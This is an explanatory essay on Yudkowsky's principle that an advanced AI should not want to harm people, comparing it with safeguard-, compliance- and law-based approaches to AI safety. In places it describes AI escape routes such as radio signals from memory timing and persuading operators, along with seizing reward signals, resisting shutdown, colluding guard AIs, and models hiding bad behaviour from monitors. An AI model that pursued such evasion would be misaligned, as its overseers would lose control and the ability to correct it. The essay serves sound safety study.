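# "Niceness is the first line of defense": Yudkowsky's principle that an advanced AI should not want to do harm

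## What the principle says and where it comes from

"Niceness is the first line of defense" is the principle that designers of advanced artificial intelligence should first try to build an AI that has no wish to harm anyone, and only then add barriers and switches that might restrain it if they have failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it for Arbital, an online reference work. He set out much of his thinking there on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that are safe and worthwhile to run.

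Yudkowsky states the principle in three sentences in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, a page he last edited on 18 January 2017. For any sufficiently advanced artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI that can reason and act across roughly the whole range of human tasks), the first line of defense is "building an AI that does not want to hurt you". Everything else, such as boxing the AI (isolating it from the outside world) or keeping it off the Internet, is a backstop in case the main design fails. He advises designers to think as if these measures did not exist while they work on the AI itself, because the measures distract them from picturing an AGI that would not want to hurt people however much power it had.

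"Niceness" here means not wanting to do harm, so an AI could be curt with everyone and still qualify. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, the parent page, summarizes the principle in one line and adds a condition that the principle's own page leaves out, which is that the AI should also not want to "defeat your safety measures". The added condition matters because an AI that wished everyone well might still want to disable its off-switch, reasoning that it could do more good while running. The summary also applies the principle to "partially superhuman" systems, so designers cannot put it off until an AI outperforms people at everything.

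### Arbital and its principles

Yudkowsky proposed Arbital in 2014 to Alexei Andreev, who turned the idea down, changed his mind, and began programming it in January 2015. As Andreev (2018) recounts in *Arbital postmortem*, they wanted a better Wikipedia, where each page would explain one concept and the site would order the pages to suit what each reader already knew. They most wanted to explain AI safety, but they feared that a site about AI safety alone, written mostly by one author, would never win wide acceptance. The team therefore turned to mathematics and later to online debate, but neither attracted enough writers. In *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev (2017) conceded that both attempts had failed and mentioned that Yudkowsky was still writing about alignment on the site.

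The project ended that year and the website decayed. In February 2025 the team that runs LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages into LessWrong's wiki. The LessWrong team (2025) estimated in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that Yudkowsky had contributed about a quarter of a million words. The niceness page is short because it is one of many linked entries, and it relies on related entries for its definitions and most of its argument.

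Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* defines a "principle" as something designers want, in a broad sense, for the whole AI, and which has already shaped narrower proposals for parts of it. Contributors were supposed to use the word only for ideas that had informed more than one specific design and that more than one person thought were good. Other ideas could be posted as "proposed principles". The label therefore indicates only influence and agreement, since an idea could qualify without anyone having built an AI that followed it.

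The same page gives the non-adversarial principle as an example: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." The niceness principle is a special case of it. The non-adversarial principle informed several proposals, including utility indifference, a way of setting an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown.

The non-adversarial principle is broader than niceness because it applies to every part of an AI's design, and a design can violate it even when the AI is certain to lose against its operators. Suppose the operators think an AI is not ready to act on the Internet. According to Arbital, they should first ask how to build an AI that would not try to do anything on the Internet even if it gained access, rather than how to air-gap it (leave it with no connection to any outside network). If the AI keeps searching for a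 way through the air gap, its designers have violated the principle, even if it never finds one and harms nobody.

### Direction, limitation and opposition

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways of getting good behavior out of an advanced AI, using Internet access as an example. It uses these distinctions to separate backstops from the main design.

Direction means getting the AI to want the right outcomes in some domain. Operators can give a well-directed AI full access to the Internet, and it will use that access well. This requires the AI both to want to do good and to understand well enough which actions have good outcomes.

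Limitation means keeping the AI from thinking or acting in domains where nobody has yet made its aims safe. If someone plugs an Internet feed into a limited AI, it leaves the connection alone because its programmers have not put the Internet on the list of subjects it may think about.

In opposition, the operators assume that the AI would do something harmful if it could, and they try to stop it. Here they air-gap the computers and put the processors inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. They hope that an AI determined to reach the Internet will not find a way, such as timing its memory accesses so that the circuits emit mobile-phone signals.

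A possible fourth category, "stabilizing", covers engineering soundness, such as code that does not leak memory. A sufficiently advanced AI would fix memory leaks and similar faults in itself, but a less advanced one might not, and an early error could have lasting effects on how it develops.

Arbital restates the niceness principle in these terms. Designers should imagine that every oppositional measure is missing or has failed, and think only about direction and limitation. Then they add opposition "just in case". The restated principle is broader than the title suggests, because an AI whose aims regarding the Internet are still flawed can satisfy it, provided that the AI stays out of that domain of its own accord. Designers do not have to give an AI good judgment about everything before they can call it safe.

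Limitation and opposition can look identical from outside, since in both cases the AI never uses the Internet. The difference shows when somebody connects the cable by mistake. The limited AI still ignores the network, because the restraint is part of how it chooses what to think about and do, but the caged AI has nothing left to restrain it. This is the reason for the advice to plan as though the AI will get Internet access on some random Tuesday. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* makes a stronger demand of the same kind, that an AI should remain safe even if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything.

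### The version of 2001

Yudkowsky had held the core of this view for more than fifteen years by then. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length work from the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name), used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Section 4.7, "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude" (starting on p. 50), criticises the habit of treating an AI like a person whose rebellion or betrayal one fears. People with this attitude pile up safeguards against dangers that would arise only long after the AI had started to go wrong. Yudkowsky thought their effort was misdirected: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

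Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with figures from stories about wishes, such as the djinn, which resents its orders and twists their wording, and the golem, which follows the words and misses the point. He complained that much of the debate about AI at the time consisted of wording the wish ever more carefully. He argued that a mind correctly interprets the wishes it forms itself, and that misinterpretation begins when one party imposes a wish on another. Someone who decides to cross the street, for example, doesn't worry about reading that decision as an instruction to pave it over. The programmer should therefore recreate in the AI whatever in their own mind produced the wish, so that the AI would arrive at the same wish unaided. He called the result "unity of will". Because actual programmers have faults, he wanted the AI to share the will of an idealised version of the programmer or,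 better still, of an idealised altruistic human.

This scheme included safeguards, which the AI and its programmers would work on together. A Friendly AI should see the need for them as clearly as its makers do, if only because radiation might flip a bit in its memory and produce an intelligence that it would itself consider unfriendly. Yudkowsky joked that a programmer who slipped into thinking about "controlling" the AI would lose their "Friendship programmer's license".

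In the 2017 pages, Yudkowsky still opposes adversarial design but asks for less. *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, a companion page he last edited in February 2017, describes an AI that positively wants its safeguards as the higher level of alignment, but he is wary of aiming for it. An AI that wants its off-switch might substitute its own ideas of what an off-switch should do. One that wants to stay in its box might build a superintelligence outside the box to make extra sure that it stayed in. Many safeguards also take effect only after something else has gone wrong, perhaps without anyone noticing, which is a bad time to depend on the AI's motives being exactly right. For practical purposes, he would rather have an AI that leaves the safety measures alone and has no incentive to change how they work.

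He allows one exception, which carries over from the earlier text. In 2001 he insisted that any feature of a self-modifying AI must be one that the AI would restore if somebody deleted it. The 2017 page makes a similar point about safety measures written as code inside the AI. An AI that is indifferent to such code will tend to leave it out the next time it rewrites itself, so tolerance is not enough here and the AI needs a positive reason to keep the code.

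The other concession is to limit the AI. *Creating Friendly AI* ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, arguing that such solutions fail in the long run. Arbital's limited AI does not quite break that rule, since it can be as intelligent as its makers like within the domains they have opened to it, but it falls far short of a mind that shares its makers' will. The lower target fits another of Arbital's principles, minimality, under which the builders of the first aligned AGI should have it do no more than necessary, using the least dangerous kinds of thinking that will work.

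### Two misreadings

The principle is meant to be used alongside safeguards. Its parent page on Arbital says that however strong a design looks, its builders would "probably still be wise to airgap an AI under development". The page compares such safeguards to the concrete containment shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but no plant's operating plan includes a meltdown for the shell to contain. An AI's backstops should likewise be kept for emergencies and not relied on in normal operation. According to Arbital, if the AI did try to escape, the operators should be astonished and look for the strong-seeming assumption that had failed, since the attempt would be evidence of a broken design even if the containment worked.

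Yudkowsky's principle is about what designers should build, though the title can also suggest a forecast that AI will turn out nice if people leave it alone. The surrounding pages give reasons to expect otherwise by default. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. An AI that makes paperclips and an AI that makes diamonds have very different final goals, but both do better if they have more matter and energy and nobody switches them off. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* presents this as a claim about most possible goals, with room for exceptions that somebody would have to build on purpose.

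Designers also can't make an AI nice by listing what it must not do. If its goals stay the same, it turns to its nearest unblocked strategy, the harmful plan closest to the one they have just forbidden. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of programmers who tell an AI to make people happy and then discover that it is planning to give them heroin. When they penalise heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every drug they can name, it starts inventing a new one, and later it considers paying humans to administer the heroin. Each patch works until the AI becomes a little smarter and sees more options.

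Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down, even when its other goals give it a reason to resist. A corrigible AI has no incentive to deceive. The aim, according to Arbital's *Corrigibility*, is "not to design agents that want to deceive but can't". This applies the niceness principle to the AI's dealings with its operators. No general method for achieving corrigibility existed when these pages were written, and Arbital calls the question of how to implement the non-adversarial principle "a major open problem".

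## The case for relying on the AI's motives first

Yudkowsky has four main arguments for working on an AI's motives before its containment, and he often doesn't distinguish between them. They rest on different assumptions, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

### The argument from search

Arbital describes an AI as searching for strategies that achieve its goals. If its task is to put one strawberry on a plate, it searches the strategies it can imagine for one that ends with a strawberry on the plate. If its goals also give it a reason to reach the Internet, and its operators have removed every cable, it keeps looking for another route. Removing the cables works only as long as the AI doesn't find one.

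This means the operators have to establish much more than an ordinary engineer does. In *AI safety mindset*, a companion page from 2017, Yudkowsky explains why with a distinction from mathematical logic. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, while someone guarding a secret needs a design that defeats every attack the adversary can mount. The second task is harder, and success at it is also harder to recognize, because a long run of failed attacks only makes it likely that the next one will fail too.

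Designers can test an AI's containment only against the escape routes they think of, so the routes to worry about are the ones they haven't imagined. Arbital concedes that neither the phone-signal trick nor an AI persuading its operators to release it would be a surprise, since people were able to imagine both.

There is some evidence that searches find such routes. *MIRI's Approach*, a post from Yudkowsky's institute, describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection) to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution did not use the capacitors that human designers consider essential. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the programmers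 had thought to simulate radio reception. The experiment shows that even a simple search can find a solution outside the range its designers had in mind, though not that a search will get through any given barrier.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the real world nearly always offers more strategies than people can list. Arbital's *Real is rich* illustrates this with a game of chess. A player who wants to win can look for a better move, but can also annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or switch the pieces when nobody is watching. As a rough figure, the page recommends assuming at least a one-in-three chance that any superintelligence with more than the very simplest options has strategies people could not foresee. The exception is an AI that can only report whether a statement has a proof from the standard axioms of set theory.

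One in three is far too high a risk to take with a superintelligence, but it is far from proof that containment must fail. The argument is also weaker for a less capable AI. If the operators can think of everything the AI can, they can reasonably expect its search to find nothing.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that designing an AI's goals also involves a claim about "every" alternative. Anyone who expects a goal to produce a certain result is claiming that no other result the AI could reach would satisfy the goal better. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal from them. So the search argument doesn't show that good motives are easier to design than a good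 box. It favors motives because getting them right ends the harmful search, whereas even a good box has to keep defeating that search for as long as the AI runs.

### The argument from responsibility

Everything that happens inside a computer follows from what its builders set running, even when an AI rewrites itself, because the old code produced the new. Arbital concludes that the builders are responsible for any computation that searches for ways to hurt them. If the search succeeds, they have caused a disaster. If it fails, they have wasted the computing power it used. Either way, the design works against itself, like a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down again.

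This argument doesn't require the AI to be clever, unlike the argument from search, because even a hopeless escape attempt counts against the design. But it does assume that the builders could have run something else.

Designers can leave a refrigerator out of a toaster because it is a separate part. It is less obvious that they can leave a harmful search out of an AI, since it may come as part of a useful one. Because of instrumental convergence, an AI that looks for any way to fetch the coffee will, if it is smart enough, also look for ways to avoid being switched off. Arbital acknowledges that many searches people want to run contain smaller searches they would rather not run. The advice to "write different code" therefore helps only someone who knows how to build an AI that fetches the coffee without resisting being switched off.

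The argument is even weaker for systems that developers train. The developers of a large language model choose a network, data and a way of scoring the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve. They don't write the model's behavior line by line. If the finished model contains a search for ways around its operators, nobody decided to put it there, and possibly nobody knows it exists. The developers are still responsible for training and running the model, but the answer to Arbital's question of why they would write such a program is that they didn't know they had.

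MIRI was aware of the difficulty. *MIRI's Approach* warned that researchers were making neural networks more powerful without a solid idea of what went on inside them, and predicted that any highly reliable AI would need at least some parts built from the ground up for safety. Yudkowsky had gone further in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), saying he knew of no technique that could turn a powerful engine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI. He thought one might exist, but that it was too optimistic to count on it.

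On that view, the argument from responsibility is a reason not to build powerful AI by training at all. For developers who train their systems anyway, it still supports the narrower conclusion that they should look for harmful searches. If they find one, they should treat it as a defect to remove, even if their safeguards are holding, though the argument doesn't provide a way to remove it.

### The argument from security

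*AI safety mindset* contains a dialogue between a cryptographer and the builder of a program that carries out a dangerous action only if it receives the right password. The builder has locked the machine in a fortress and proved mathematically that the program can't act without the password and can only ever answer yes or no. The cryptographer still expects to get the password by timing the answers, which the proof didn't cover. The program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. With enough guesses, an attacker can work out the password character by character.

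More walls would not have helped. The cryptographer compares the fortress to a gate a hundred meters high in the middle of a desert, which an attacker can walk around. Timing attacks are real, and Yudkowsky cites one that researchers demonstrated against secure web servers in 2003.

However, the dialogue also gives some support to backstops. The cryptographer scolds the builder for leaving out two routine precautions, which are scrambling the stored password and limiting the rate of guesses. Neither would have closed the timing leak, but each would have made it harder to exploit. Security professionals take such precautions even when they believe a system is already secure.

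Yudkowsky then adapts a remark by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier into three levels of security. The first stops a little brother from reading your files. The second stops a major government, or at least forces it to send someone to break into the house, and people can achieve it with enormous effort. The third would stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants. Yudkowsky thinks this level is unobtainable, and that people would struggle to know if they had reached it. The gap in ability might be like the one between a mouse and a human. An AI that can show people information can probably manipulate them, and nobody has shown a human brain to be secure. He advises people to avoid having such an adversary.

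This argument depends heavily on how much more capable the AI is than the people trying to contain it. The range between a government's hackers and a mind as far beyond people as people are beyond mice is wide, and an AI somewhere in that range might be containable at great expense. Yudkowsky's three levels do not show where containment stops working.

The argument also assumes that the defenders can't close the gap by using other AIs as guards. Yudkowsky accepts that superintelligences might be able to secure themselves against one another. But he expects that they could also cooperate against their operators, even where each would seem to gain by betraying the other, and he complains that people who propose using AIs as guards rarely try to work out how the AIs would defeat the scheme. This is a reason to distrust guards that are superintelligent and badly motivated, but it has less force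 against weaker guards or guards with sound motives.

Yudkowsky is suspicious of complicated defenses in general. The German Enigma cipher machine scrambled letters with a set of rotating wheels, and its designers later added a reflector that sent each letter back through them. Because of the reflector, the machine could never encode a letter as itself, which helped the codebreakers. Yudkowsky infers that safety schemes with many parts are less likely to work. The lesson applies best to parts that interact, as Enigma's did. AI companies practice defense in depth, where several separate safeguards each have a chance to catch a failure. Enigma is a poor objection to this approach because adding a separate safeguard, such as an air gap, doesn't weaken the others, such as the lock on the door.

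In this argument, safeguards play the role of a nuclear reactor's containment shell, which engineers build even though they don't plan on a meltdown. Arbital warns against letting the shell change how engineers think about the core, so that a meltdown starts to seem tolerable. An air gap could make an AI's designers complacent in the same way.

Comparing AI safeguards to a reactor's containment shell overstates their reliability in one respect, because an AI can search for weaknesses in its safeguards and molten fuel can't. Engineers can estimate the heat and pressure of an accident and build a shell to withstand them, but nobody can calculate in the same way what an escaping AI will try. A backstop for an AI therefore deserves less trust than a reactor's shell. It is most likely to help when the AI's motives have failed but its abilities are still modest.

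### The omnipotence test

In the omnipotence test, designers ask whether the AI would still be safe if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. If they expect a disaster, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the situation. Yudkowsky compares them to NASA engineers who discover that a space probe's software will crash if seven planets line up. The engineers would fix the software even if the planets were never going to line up during the mission, because the crash shows that the program handles some more general case wrongly. Yudkowsky admits that this would be a poor use of effort on an ordinary word processor, but he thinks it suits projects where a single failure is catastrophic and nobody gets a second try.

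An AI doesn't have to handle unlimited power well to pass the test, as long as it fails safely. Suppose the programmers plan to watch for unexpected jumps in the AI's abilities and press a pause button if they see one. This works only if no jump is too fast for them to react to. Arbital proposes that the AI should instead detect any new ability that nobody has vetted and pause itself until the programmers approve. The AI could also use only the kinds of plan its users have already allowed, so that it doesn't act on new options that suddenly open up.

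The test assumes that people can't put reliable limits on how quickly an advanced AI will gain power or how much it will gain. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, partly because giving an AI ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips. This is a good reason to expect large gains, but a weaker reason to expect gains so sudden that nobody notices them. The test doesn't rely on a forecast of sudden gains, though, since it requires only that the AI's safety not depend on a forecast that they won't happen.

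That caution has the drawback of ruling out designs that would be safe within limits their makers understand. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, acknowledges this drawback in *Robustness to Scale* (2018), where he asks whether a proposal would still work if the AI became much more capable. He worries about plans that fail this test, but accepts that people may have to rely on some of them and take care not to push them too far.

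Nobody can run the omnipotence test as an experiment. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, explains in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that if safety depends on an AI turning down chances to seize control, its developers can't safely give it a real chance to see what it does. They have to predict what it would do from their understanding of its design, which is hardest for the same trained systems that pose a problem for the argument from responsibility.

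A critic in the comments on Arbital's page raised a different question, whether an AI made of many subsystems had to stay safe even if one of them became omniscient and the others did not. Archived copies leave out the names, but another participant calls him "Paul". He was apparently Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center; Christiano (2015) also commented elsewhere on Arbital. He thought this kind of safety would be nice to have but was ambitious, and he did not expect one subsystem to get far ahead of the rest without the AI systems that design new ones noticing. He anticipated the reply that a design which fails when the gap is large enough should not be trusted when it is small, but he did not find it compelling where people could say fairly precisely how small a gap was safe.

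The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was an emphatic yes. A system that becomes dangerous when one part gets too much smarter than another should detect the gap and hold back the stronger part, shut down or fail safely in some other way. He also asked what would keep the AI safe if the gap did appear. The third participant observed that Paul had called the situation unlikely, not safe.

Later work makes the disagreement more concrete. MIRI describes an agent in which one part forms beliefs about the world and another uses those beliefs to judge how well the agent is doing. If the part that acts becomes too capable, it may find it easier to fool the other part than to do well. Garrabrant describes one subsystem that suggests plans and another that checks them for flaws. If the suggester becomes much more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

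How dangerous a gap is also depends on what the stronger part stands to gain by exploiting the weaker one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, considers a main system and a helper that oversees or trains it. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if training rewards it according to the helper's output, and less likely if its goal has little to do with that output.

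Christiano's point holds up where people can measure the gap, because they can then test a limit rather than guess at it, and engineers rely on tested limits all the time. One commenter on Garrabrant's post defended this position by arguing that a model should be almost equally capable before and after a single training step. Another replied that a model learning both sides of an unequal contest, such as suggesting plans and checking them, might improve faster at one side than the other. The discussion settled on these unequal contests as the interesting cases, and they are also where a safe limit is hardest to state.

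Yudkowsky's reply is strongest as an argument against omitting the check. Anyone who can say precisely which gap is safe already knows most of what is needed to build a detector, and the low odds of a dangerous gap are a weak reason not to build it. But a detector works only if it notices the gap before the stronger subsystem can deceive it or switch it off. That seems achievable if the gap widens gradually, but a subsystem that became omniscient all at once, as in the case Christiano asked about, would outmatch the detector along with the rest of the system.

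## The case for relying on safeguards, compliance or law

None of Yudkowsky's four arguments gives developers a way to check whether an AI has the right motives, and his critics start from this problem. Some would rely on safeguards that work regardless of what the AI wants. Others would train the AI to follow written rules, or would leave its motives alone and govern it by law.

### Safeguards

Developers can test a safeguard in a way that nobody can yet test a motive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm. It describes four kinds of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

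Two of these depend on the AI's motives. Developers might argue from the training process that the AI must have learned the intended goal, but they would struggle to show that training covered every situation the AI will meet. They might instead understand the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, but Shah and colleagues admit that researchers are far from being able to do this.

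Inability and supervision cases can succeed even if the AI's motives are bad. In an inability case, developers show that the AI could not cause severe harm if it tried. In a supervision case, they show that they would notice harmful output and correct it in time. They can collect evidence for both by assuming the worst about the AI's motives. A red team (people who play the attacker) makes the model attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage to see how far it gets. If developers can test safeguards this way but not motives, it seems reckless to let protection depend on motives.

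Safeguards may also improve the defenders' odds. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detection means the attacker, rather than the defender, has to succeed every time. Someone who wants a dangerous answer from an AI has to get past its refusals only once, but if the developers are watching, that person has to escape notice on every attempt. Barak is writing about human attackers. An AI that needed many steps to do harm would face similar odds, though detection would not help if a single unnoticed step were enough to cause the harm.

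The reply, which follows from the argument from search, is that a red team's failure to get past the safeguards is good evidence only about AIs that are no better than the red team at finding a way past them. Supervision also depends on the AIs' motives. People cannot review everything a fast AI produces, so developers use other AIs as monitors, and Shah and colleagues warn that the safety case has to allow for monitors that are misaligned themselves.

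### DeepMind's two lines of defense

Shah and colleagues propose safeguards as a second line of defense. They want developers to first train a model that pursues the goals they intended. If that fails, measures around the model, such as monitoring and access control, should still prevent severe harm. To design these measures, developers treat the AI as an untrusted insider, much as a company might treat an employee who could be a spy.

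This order of work follows the niceness principle. Developers may want to monitor an AI during training, but the paper warns that training it to satisfy the monitor may teach it to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up. The AI would then be moving to what Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy.

The plans differ in how well their proponents expect training to work. Shah and colleagues expect it to leave some holes in practice, so their safeguards are closer to equipment they expect to use than to Yudkowsky's containment shell.

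They also don't require their approach to hold against an arbitrarily capable AI, as something like the omnipotence test would. They assume that abilities will grow without large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They plan for an AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work. If the assumption holds, each model will be only somewhat more capable than one they have already tested, and people should notice mistakes while they can still correct them. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. But they concede that a single leap from today's chatbots to an AI that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major problem they had not foreseen.

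Shah and colleagues also have a practical reason for planning this way. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favor measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. Approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready by then. Yudkowsky could answer that an unsound design is unsafe even when time is short. That is a good reason to wait, but waiting achieves little if less careful developers go ahead, and Shah and colleagues leave that problem to governance.

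### Safety from limited ability

It is unclear whether either of DeepMind's lines of defense is what keeps current models safe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cited alignment, safeguards and limits on what its models could do covertly. It thought a model was very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. Safeguards would be needed most in that case, but Anthropic thought them "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm, compared with "likely" for misalignment that it knew about or that appeared only in certain contexts.

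METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

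This kind of safety fails the omnipotence test because it depends on the AI's lack of power. People are still safe from a model too weak to hurt them, whatever it wants. But that protection shrinks as models improve, and developers are constantly trying to improve them.

Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that safety cases based on a model's inability to do harm might soon stop applying. Anthropic listed among the limitations of its own analysis that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concerned the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

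### Whether security could replace good motives

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, went much further than DeepMind. He dismissed questions about an AI's goals as vague and anthropomorphic, and thought the only useful questions were about computer security, above all the security of property rights. His model was symmetric-key cryptography, in which the sender and receiver share a secret key. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no computer can break ciphers that rest on them. Szabo argued that if people could protect their machines from malicious software equally well, the software's intelligence and goals would not matter.

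This would be a strong answer to Yudkowsky's argument from security, since extra intelligence would not help an attacker do something mathematically infeasible. Wei Dai, another pioneer of digital money, once held a similar view and wrote Crypto++, a widely used cryptography library, partly to help defend people against future hostile intelligences. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), he gives two reasons for changing his mind.

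Dai saw little hope that people could defend their property against intelligences smarter than themselves, partly because attackers seem to have the economic advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Szabo had pointed to a 2004 report on making Windows XP safe from viruses, but eight years later malware was still easily getting past the newest operating systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which exist to provide security, had contained flaws that left the systems running them open to attack.

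Dai's other reason is that nobody can define security in full generality without talking about goals. Suppose someone lives in an impregnable fortress, and a hostile AI talks them into giving up their own goals with an extremely convincing but wrong argument. It is hard to say that the owner's property rights are still intact, even though the AI never breached the walls. Or suppose the AI alters a robot servant so that it works for the AI while believing that it still serves its owner. Nobody can say that the AI has subverted the servant without saying whose goals the servant ought to have. Dai concluded that fully solving security is not very different from building a Friendly AI.

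Unlike the argument about goals, the economic argument depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, which AIs that find and repair flaws could shift toward defenders. The argument about goals leaves room for ordinary precautions, because an engineer can air-gap a computer without a theory of what its owner wants, but it counts against Szabo's suggestion that people could work on security and ignore goals.

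### Compliance

Barak wants AI to show "robust reasonable compliance", and he disagrees with people who want it to love humanity. This means that where its written specification is clear, the AI should follow it exactly. Elsewhere it should follow the spirit of the rules in a way that ordinary people would find reasonable, and Barak suggests a jury as the standard. It should also keep to the specification when an adversary supplies part of its input.

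Barak mistrusts attempts to derive all good conduct from one or two principles. Countries rely on many more rules. The United States has a constitution, hundreds of thousands of pages of laws and regulations, and courts to settle conflicts between them. An AI that reasons from a love of humanity might decide that people would be best off under a benevolent AI dictatorship. Barak would rather it behave like a doctor or lawyer. Clients trust these professionals partly because they follow a code even when they think breaking it would serve the greater good. It is also easier for outsiders to check whether an AI has followed a rule than whether it loves them.

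Barak accepts, as a drawback of his approach, that it rules out an AI that would overrule its chain of command on moral grounds, as he takes Stanislav Petrov to have done. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. The approach also rules out an AI version of John Brown, the American abolitionist, whose view of slavery was a minority view in his time. Barak thinks people should write the rules and decide when to break them.

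Whether this conflicts with the niceness principle depends on why the AI complies. If it follows the rules only while somebody is watching, its operators are relying on opposition. Barak asks for more, describing alignment as "doing the right thing, even when you are out of the training distribution", meaning in situations unlike any the AI met in training. Such an AI must have some lasting disposition to keep to the rules. He also requires it to notice loopholes and decline to use them. Nobody can list all the loopholes in advance, so the AI has to care about what the rules are for.

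This kind of compliance is a motive, and it resembles corrigibility, which Yudkowsky also wanted. But it does not guarantee niceness, because a perfectly compliant AI is only as harmless as its specification. Barak acknowledges that someone could write a specification that tells an AI to do as much harm as possible.

Barak thinks humanity could survive such an AI, because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its current weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He expects people to remain fairly safe as long as the AIs working for defenders outmatch those working for attackers. This would require most of the powerful AIs to comply with people who mean well, and he admits that nobody yet knows how to achieve robust compliance. AIs that come from the same training are likely to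 share the same faults. Defenders would also have to cope with every dangerous new technology, including any that strongly favors the attacker.

A different objection is that some of what people want is hard to put into a specification. An AI can easily work out what someone means by "make me money", but it would need to care about the person to do well at making their life meaningful. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, would add "lovingly" to Barak's formula for a similar reason. Barak thinks "reasonable" already covers basic human empathy, and he does want AIs to care about people. He thinks an AI should rely on that care when its instructions are unclear or incomplete, but not to override a clear one. The remaining dispute is mostly about which should prevail when the AI's care for people conflicts with a clear rule.

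### Law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AIs will value. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected disaster if a powerful AI had the wrong values, and thought even an AI indifferent to human existence would probably not leave humans alive in the long run. Hanson replies that people have had the same fears about foreigners, but over the centuries have learned to live alongside strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. These work between parties who want different things, as long as each can understand the other and predict what it will do. Shared tastes can even make matters worse. If humans and robots both love sea views, they will bid against each other for the same houses, so humans do better if the robots prefer mountains.

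In 2009, Hanson compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. He argued that sensible retirees look for low prices, people they like and a place where nobody will steal their savings, rather than consulting surveys of the inhabitants' values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will be in a similar position, with few skills to sell and a need for neighbors who respect their property. He thinks a modest share of such a rich economy could keep humans comfortable.

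Retirees, however, move to countries where police already enforce the law and are not vastly weaker than the residents. Hanson's proposal needs a reason for far stronger AIs to obey the law when they could take what humans own. His answer is that humans and AIs should live under the same institutions that the AIs use to keep the peace among themselves, so that an AI that robbed humans would weaken rules that protect it from other AIs.

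The argument for relying on law is somewhat persuasive if there are many AIs and they need the law to restrain one another. It is much less so if they can agree to exclude humans from the law's protection. Colonial powers, for example, upheld property rights among their own citizens while taking land from people who could not stop them.

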